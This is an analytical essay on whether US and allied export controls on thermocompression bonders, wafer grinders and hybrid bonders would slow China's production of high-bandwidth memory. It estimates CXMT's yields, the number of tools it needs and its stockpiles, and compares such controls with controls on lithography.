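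A Reuters report from August 2026 suggests that even foreign chipmakers may turn to Chinese tools. According to Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026), three unnamed sources said that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing AMEC's etching machines for their Chinese plants for about two years, as a hedge against tighter American controls. Samsung denied testing or considering AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

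If the sources are right, the tests suggest interest in Chinese tools, but they also show how slow adoption can be. AMEC already supplies leading Chinese chipmakers, and an analyst at TechInsights says Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones. Yet two years of tests had led to no decision on wider use. The report does not mention bonders or grinders. If Japan restricted Disco, the Korean packaging plants in Chongqing and Suzhou would have a similar reason to test Hwatsing's machines, but nobody has reported such tests.

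### Would it have happened without the controls?

China wanted its own chip tools long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 state plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. Allen cites a 2015 government roadmap that aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and 30 per cent of those for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main controls. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, even though the United States never restricted exports of that equipment.

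In 2016, with backing from a Chinese state fund, Tongfu obtained a permanent, royalty-free licence to packaging technology from the American chip designer AMD. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, points out that controls introduced years later can't take it back. Tongfu is now one of the firms preparing to stack CXMT's memory.

Reinsch and colleagues accept that the ambition is old but argue that Chinese chipmakers largely ignored it and kept buying the best foreign tools until October 2022, when losing access became a real danger. An employee of an American chip company told Whitney that the controls had "poured 'jet fuel' on the Chinese innovation economy". Reinsch and colleagues' argument is better than the simple before-and-after comparison because it explains why the same government targets had more effect once buyers feared losing access.

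Allen's figures on research spending don't fit very well with the argument that controls push Chinese firms to develop their own tools. Spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the later controls added little to China's enthusiasm for domestic tools, which was already near its maximum, and cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. He also says that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

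If controls drove localisation, Chinese firms should have progressed most with the tools that Washington restricts most, but the opposite is true of ion implanters and polishers. American lists cover ion implanters, and Hwatsing cites estimates that Chinese makers supply less than 20 per cent of those for older chips and less than 5 per cent of those for advanced ones. Polishers are absent from the main lists, yet Hwatsing dominates polisher purchases at some factories. The reason is probably that implanters are harder to make. Bernstein's analysis, which Allen cites, also found that market and technical complexity predict Chinese progress better than controls do.

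The United States has no countrywide control on bonders or grinders, yet Hwatsing and Piotech brought theirs to customers in 2023. Such a control therefore can't have caused these products, but fear of one might have. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to YMTC, the company put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on replacing American technology. Chinese companies had just watched the United States nearly bankrupt the telecoms firm ZTE by cutting off its supplies. If the threat of controls is enough to speed up replacement, much of the acceleration has already happened, and leaving bonders uncontrolled now would not undo it.

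### Years of delay against years of development

Acceleration doesn't by itself make a control pointless. Suppose a Chinese TC bonder would be ready in five years if foreign bonders stayed on sale, and in three years if they didn't. The control saves Chinese toolmakers two years of development, but Chinese memory makers spend up to three years without a good bonder. They lose less if they have stockpiled machines or don't need the tool yet:

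delay gained = date the Chinese tool is ready under the control − date the buyer first goes short

The buyer runs short when its stock no longer covers its need for the tool. All figures in this table are invented and are in years from the start of a control.

| Case | Chinese tool ready without control | Ready with control | Buyer first goes short | Delay gained | Development saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
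| Grinder | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TC bonder | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TC bonder, large stockpile | 5 | 3 | 3 | None | 2 |
| Hybrid bonder, not needed for 3 years | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The value of the two results depends on one's priorities. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI are decisive might gladly trade two years of later advantage for two years of delay now. Someone who cares more about Hanmi's and Disco's long-term position would not, because the companies would face a capable Chinese competitor sooner, first in China and then perhaps in other countries. A government that uses the control early also can't hold it in reserve for a crisis.

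Published judgements of export controls on chip equipment in general differ. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* says the controls have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. Reinsch, in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, agrees that they held China back in the short term but thinks the harm to American industry may eventually outweigh the benefit. He adds that the long term in this sector is only a few years.

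Of the three tools, controlling TC bonders would cause the most delay on present evidence, because HBM makers need them now and no Chinese company has publicly shown its own machine stacking memory in volume. That delay could shrink quickly if CXMT has already bought enough machines, or if its method lets it use a less demanding placement machine. Controlling grinders would achieve less, because Hwatsing already has bulk orders from memory makers. Controlling hybrid bonders early could encourage Chinese firms to develop their own for several years before HBM makers need the machines, but waiting would let HBM makers stockpile them.

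Restricting parts as well as finished tools could make the controls more worthwhile, because Chinese firms would take longer to develop their own tools. Hwatsing plans to spend some of its new funding on designing its own key components and consumables, partly to avoid relying on outside suppliers, which suggests that it still relies on some. The length of the delay depends as much on whether Japanese and European suppliers would withhold parts as on whether Disco and Hanmi stop selling finished machines.

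## Would denying the tools limit China's output of high-bandwidth memory?

A control on bonders or grinders lowers HBM output only if a factory has more good DRAM chips than its machines can thin and stack. For eight-chip stacks:

good stacks = (good DRAM chips ÷ 8, or the stacks the tools can build, whichever is smaller) × share of stacks that work

Suppose CXMT gets 4 million good chips a month, enough to start 500,000 stacks. If it had enough tools for 800,000 stacks, it could lose a third of the tools and still make as much HBM as before, but if it had only enough for 500,000, the same loss would cut its output by a third. The chokepoint argument therefore holds only if tools are scarcer than chips, and most of the evidence suggests that chips are scarcer.

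### What Chinese firms make now

CXMT began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, about two years earlier than expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. It first aimed to produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba, 2026) relayed a ZDNet Korea report that the company was still testing the product and had placed no orders for mass production. In April, *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai) described the same doubts about the schedule.

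CXMT then seems to have changed course. In June, Wang and colleagues thought it might skip HBM3 for the next generation, HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027. By August it was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the accelerator designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

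In October *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the output was usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

The two most recent reports differ on China's HBM production. On 25 November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026), published on 6 December, reports, citing a Morgan Stanley note, that CXMT began mass production of HBM3E in November at a yield of about 40 per cent. Both could be right, because a company can start mass production while making very little.

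CXMT set a target of HBM3 by the end of 2026. No report shows HBM3 itself in mass production, but if Morgan Stanley is right, CXMT is mass-producing memory that it calls HBM3E and that performs roughly like HBM3. For an accelerator designer, the two are nearly equivalent.

Other Chinese firms are further behind. Tom's Hardware reported that Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) has bought the equipment for its planned 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but in January was still developing its TSV process and had no DRAM of its own. The packaging company JCET has shown an HBM3E packaging design, but doesn't make memory chips. According to research from the bank Nomura, relayed by Freedom Bunker, YMTC may switch some new production lines to DRAM and develop HBM with packaging partners. Huawei already ships accelerators with its own brand of HBM and won't say who makes it, so estimates for CXMT may not cover everything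 China produces.

Those estimates vary a lot. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Grunewald and Akula put Chinese output at 7 million "dies", but they must mean stacks, because 7 million stacks, at eight per accelerator, would yield about 610,000 working accelerators if 70 per cent of them worked, which is close to their figure of 600,000.

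A third estimate starts from wafer counts. Wang and colleagues think that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. An HBM chip is a little over a centimetre across, so about 500 fit on a wafer. At the yields in Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT would make about 3.2 million stacks in 2026 if the number of wafers rose steadily over the year.

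### Are chips or good joints scarcer?

That model assumes that 35 per cent of the DRAM chips for eight-chip HBM3 pass their tests on the wafer and that 70 per cent of the finished stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. On these assumptions, the larger loss for the eight-chip product is in the wafers. Perfect stacking would raise output by 43 per cent, while raising the wafer yield to the 85 to 90 per cent that Wang and colleagues consider normal for a mature process would multiply it by about two and a half. They still call stacking the major obstacle, perhaps because they expect it to get much harder with twelve chips.

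Korea's Chosun reached a similar total by a different calculation. According to a Russian summary, *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), CXMT's initial yield on eight-chip HBM3 was 25 to 30 per cent, and about 70 per cent of those stacks passed the final tests, for an overall yield of 18 to 21 per cent. According to the report, the TSVs and the stacking cause more of the trouble than the DRAM chips themselves.

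This disagreement may arise partly because analysts classify the same fault differently. A memory maker forms the vias while the wafer is still whole, so one analyst may count a badly filled via as a wafer fault and another as a stacking fault. A better bonder wouldn't fix a badly filled via. Nomura puts the yield on DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, above 80 per cent at CXMT's first plant in Hefei, which supports the view that the extra demands of HBM cause the losses.

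Morgan Stanley's figure of 40 per cent also suggests that wafer yield mattered most, if it measures the same thing as Wang and colleagues' 25 per cent. With only 35 per cent of chips passing, even perfect stacking could not have raised the total yield above 35 per cent. If the stacking yield stayed at 70 per cent, the wafer yield must have risen to about 57 per cent for the total to reach 40 per cent.

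CXMT's commercial choices also limit its HBM output. At the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. Ordinary DRAM earned it much higher margins and yielded more than three times as many bits per wafer. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Digital Today cites reports of a plan for 60,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, twice what Wang and colleagues expect by the end of that year. Beijing could push CXMT closer to that figure, which would require more stacking tools.

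For later generations, analysts mostly point to limits in the front end. Zakaria expects CXMT to stall around HBM4E because it lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which the United States and its allies already deny to China, and has no good source of advanced base chips. Zakaria doesn't think TSV etching will hold it back, since Chinese etching tools already meet the requirements. CXMT has also struggled with a new transistor material, the high-κ metal gate, but it needs practice more than equipment to fix that.

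Export controls directly restrict only the supply of bonders, and a factory with enough bonders can still have trouble with stacking. The controls could also indirectly lower yields by forcing a factory to use worse machines. TrendForce relayed a Chinese forecast that losing Hanmi's bonders would sharply slow the expansion of Chinese HBM and could raise wafer costs by nearly 30 per cent.

The best evidence of a shortage in stacking capacity itself is a delay at a plant in Shanghai. Nomura lists a 17.1 billion yuan HBM stacking and packaging factory there, apparently CXMT's, designed for about 50,000 wafers a month. Its start has slipped from mid-2026 towards the end of the year. Nomura's reason for the delay isn't public, so late delivery of machines is only one possible cause.

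### How many bonders would China need?

An advanced TC bonder places between 500 and 1,000 chips an hour and costs about $1.25 million, according to SemiAnalysis. These figures cover TC bonders in general, and a machine that stacks thin memory chips may be slower.

One million eight-chip stacks a month require 8 million placements. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the data sheet for one such machine, promises uptime above 95 per cent, or about 690 hours a month. Allowing some time for changing products and waiting for wafers brings this down to 600. At the faster speed:

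8,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 600) ≈ 13.3, so 14 machines

Failed stacks increase the number of placements needed. A factory can't easily take a finished stack apart, so it has to build another. If 30 per cent fail, making a million good stacks takes 11.4 million placements.

Throughput also depends on the bonding process. Samsung and Micron's film method has lower throughput and costs more, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the bonder maker ASMPT. SK Hynix's method, which CXMT may be adopting, requires less of the machine. Ordinary flip-chip machines place 3,000 to 10,000 chips an hour, though they may not be accurate enough. The 250 chips an hour in the table is an assumed speed for a slow film process or an old machine.

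| Case, for one million good stacks a month | Placements a month | Chips an hour | Bonders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machines, no failures | 8.0 million | 1,000 | 14 |
| Slower machines, no failures | 8.0 million | 500 | 27 |
| 30% of stacks fail | 11.4 million | 500 | 39 |
| 30% fail, slow process | 11.4 million | 250 | 77 |
| 60% fail, slow process | 20.0 million | 250 | 134 |
| 30% fail, quick placement and one melting step | 11.4 million | 3,000 | 7 |

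Worldwide sales give a rough check on the number of bonders needed. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, or 12 per cent of the world total, which implies about 830,000 wafers a month worldwide. If 70 per cent of the chips are good, stacking them would take about 970 bonders if each handles 500 chips an hour, or 1,940 if each handles 250. Yole's market estimates, at about $2 million a machine, imply sales of roughly 1,900 TC bonders for all uses from 2025 to 2028. The estimated fleet is therefore about the right size, but the comparison can't show which speed is more realistic.

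CXMT needs far fewer machines. A bonder handles only chips that have passed their tests, so a low wafer yield reduces the number of bonders a factory can keep busy. The next table uses Wang and colleagues' wafer estimates and yields, except in the last row, where the wafer yield is doubled. The grinder column assumes 10 wafers an hour.

| Date | HBM wafers a month | Good stacks a month | Bonders at 500 an hour | Bonders at 250 an hour | Grinders |
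|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 | 77,000 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| End of 2026 | 30,000 | 460,000 | 18 | 35 | 5 |
| End of 2027 | 55,000 | 840,000 | 33 | 65 | 10 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 59 | 117 | 17 |
| 2028, 70% of chips good | 100,000 | 3.1 million | 117 | 234 | 17 |

Taller stacks wouldn't change the number of bonders needed much while good chips are scarce. Each twelve-chip stack requires more placements, but the same supply of chips makes fewer stacks.

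A late control would be less effective because China needs so few bonders. At its 2024 capacity, Hanmi could build all the machines CXMT needs for the end of 2026 in less than two months. During the MATCH Act's waiting period, Chinese buyers could order the extra machines for 2027 and perhaps for 2028, if Hanmi or a rival agreed to sell them. The machines would stand idle at first, but at these prices buying them early would be a cheap precaution.

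The same numbers weaken the toolmakers' objection. CXMT would need another 41 to 82 bonders between the end of 2026 and 2028. At about 3 billion won each, they would bring in 123 to 246 billion won over two years. Even if Hanmi would otherwise have won every order, it would lose at most about three months of sales, based on its chairman's forecast. Toolmakers would lose more sales if the control also covered bonders for processors.

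The last row of the table gives opponents of controls less support. Three million stacks a month would supply about 4.6 million accelerators a year with eight stacks each, matching Morgan Stanley's forecast for Chinese accelerator shipments in 2027. A factory with that output would need 117 to 234 bonders, and buyers would find it harder to acquire that many unnoticed in a few months.

### Grinders are scarcer in the argument than in China

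No public source gives a reliable hourly output for a grinder thinning HBM wafers, so the figure of 10 wafers an hour is only illustrative. At 600 hours a month, one machine would thin 6,000 wafers. Halving the speed to allow for careful handling, breakage and a second pass would double the number of grinders in the table, to 10 at the end of 2026 and 34 in 2028. Wafers for the base chips would add about an eighth.

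Unlike a bonder, a grinder thins whole wafers, including the chips that have failed, so poor DRAM yields increase the number of grinders needed per good stack. The total is still far below the number of grinders in China, since 34 is less than a fifth of even the low estimate of what Chinese factories order from Disco in a year. CXMT's packaging partners also thin wafers for ordinary DRAM, and some of those machines could probably do HBM work. Even Hwatsing's shipments up to May exceed CXMT's estimated requirement at the end of the year, though not all of those machines went to memory makers.

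A rule limited to CXMT and its stacking partners would therefore have very little effect on Disco's sales or China's access to the tools. If officials extended it to every Chinese buyer, Disco could lose about ¥38 billion a year in grinder sales, and HBM makers would still get priority for the machines already in the country.

### Machines already in China

Nobody has published a count of the bonders and grinders in Chinese memory plants. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. Patel and colleagues likewise think the company stockpiled years' worth of tools, but neither source separates stacking tools from other equipment. Mujtaba reports that CXMT had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies for a sample run, which suggests a smaller stock, although "supplies" may mean materials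 rather than machines. XMC's equipment for 3,000 wafers a month would add at most a tenth to CXMT's capacity, and it uses a different bonding method.

It is just as unclear how long these machines could run without foreign help. Since 2022, American rules have barred companies from servicing tools that make DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, and Tom's Hardware expected this to make it particularly hard for CXMT to improve its yields on a newer 16-nanometre process. According to Nomura, CXMT has since reached a DDR5 yield above 80 per cent, with its Hefei plant running at more than 95 per cent of capacity. That is a poor result for the servicing ban, although Japanese and European engineers were largely free to keep working at Chinese plants. This evidence also concerns front-end tools. A servicing ban might affect TC bonders more than front-end tools, because bonders need precise alignment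 and recalibration whenever the product changes, or less, because they are simpler.

A small fleet of grinders for HBM uses few diamond wheels, which a factory can stockpile. The moulding compound for SK Hynix's stacking method may be harder to obtain. Zakaria reports that the Japanese supplier Namics has an exclusive arrangement with SK Hynix, and that CXMT may be buying from a Chinese company, Huahai Chengke, whose compound could take years to perfect. In that case, a commercial contract would be limiting China's HBM output, which is what advocates want a government control on bonders to do.

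### How lithography compares

Several recent advocates of export controls would focus on immersion lithography machines, the deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools that print most of the layers on China's best chips. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank, told ChinaTalk in October that lithography gives the United States and its allies their strongest leverage because its machines are by far the hardest tools for China to make. Brown expects Chinese firms to replace foreign etching and deposition tools first, and doesn't expect them to make good enough immersion machines in large numbers until sometime in the 2030s.

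China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Brown estimates that China's existing machines, even if used only for AI chips, would leave its production at about a tenth of America's through 2035. If imports continued at the recent rate, China could nearly match American production within ten years. Brown's model concerns processors more than memory, but the machines China can still buy are good enough for HBM2E and perhaps some HBM3.

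| | TC bonders | Grinders | Immersion lithography machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $1.25 million to $2 million | About $0.7 million to $1.3 million (assumed) | $60 million to $80 million |
| Machines China needs | 59 to 117 for CXMT's HBM in 2028 | 17 to 34 for CXMT's HBM in 2028 | About 220 more for all chip plants in 2027 and 2028 |
| Known stock in China | No public count | Hundreds, for all uses | 50 to 100 idle or underused |
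| Chinese substitutes | Test samples | Bulk orders | 1 to 2% of China's needs |
| Chips affected | HBM, packaged processors | Most kinds | Most advanced chips, including DRAM |

Bonders cost much less than the lithography tools needed for the same output. Korea's Economy Tribune, which Freedom Bunker cites, puts CXMT's lithography spending at about 2.2 trillion won for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity on its next processes. The bonders needed to stack HBM from that many wafers would cost 177 to 351 billion won at Hanmi's prices, between a twelfth and a sixth as much. Bonders are also easier for a country to stockpile, and a Chinese company has fewer hard problems to solve before it can copy one.

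Late controls on lithography have the same problem, though on a longer timescale. The Economy Tribune says lithography is no longer the bottleneck for Chinese memory because of the idle machines. If ASML rushed another 100 machines to China before the MATCH Act took effect, the total would be 150 to 200, against a need for about 220 in 2027 and 2028. At a steady rate of use, that stock would run out between spring and autumn 2028, somewhat earlier than Freedom Bunker's estimate of around 2029. Chinese substitutes aren't due in volume before 2030. A lithography control would therefore do little for over a year and then restrict every Chinese plant that wanted to expand, whether it made HBM, processors or memory for phones.

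That breadth is why advocates support the bill and why the Dutch government is fighting it. A bonder control would burden allied companies much less but would also achieve much less.

### Insurance against front-end controls failing

If front-end controls keep good DRAM chips scarce, a bonder control would have almost no further effect on China's output of high-bandwidth memory, because CXMT would already have spare stacking capacity. The case for back-end controls is stronger if the front-end controls fail.

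Bonders could become the scarce item in China's HBM production if good DRAM chips became plentiful, which could happen in several ways. CXMT could raise its wafer yield on the tools it already owns, as it may have done this autumn, and doubling that yield would double the number of bonders it could keep busy. YMTC could become a second supplier of DRAM. Chinese packaging firms might also obtain unstacked HBM chips from abroad, though Tom's Hardware did not know whether they could.

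A control's effect on output would depend on how many of the tools China already owned. It would probably hurt newcomers more than CXMT, which has had years to prepare. A YMTC plant that started stacking memory in 2028 would need dozens of bonders, and YMTC might have none in storage. The Shanghai stacking plant could also be vulnerable if its machines haven't arrived. But the House version of the MATCH Act no longer covers affiliates of the companies it singles out, so a subsidiary that only stacked advanced chips might still be able to buy bonders unless officials decided that a packaging plant "produces" them.

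The cost of controlling TC bonders is fairly low, since few Chinese orders are at stake. The cost is much higher for grinders, because a rule broad enough to matter would cover most Chinese chip packaging. Even then, the grinders already in China would probably be enough to keep HBM production going.

A control on hybrid bonders would be a precaution, more so than a control on the other tools. Memory makers don't expect to need hybrid bonders before HBM5, and Zakaria thinks that the lack of EUV and advanced base chips will stop CXMT around HBM4E. If that is right, front-end controls already keep China from making the generation of memory that a control on hybrid bonders would block. The control would matter if CXMT got past those limits, or if a Chinese firm used hybrid bonding to get more out of older DRAM. XMC has the bonding technology to do the latter but lacks the DRAM.
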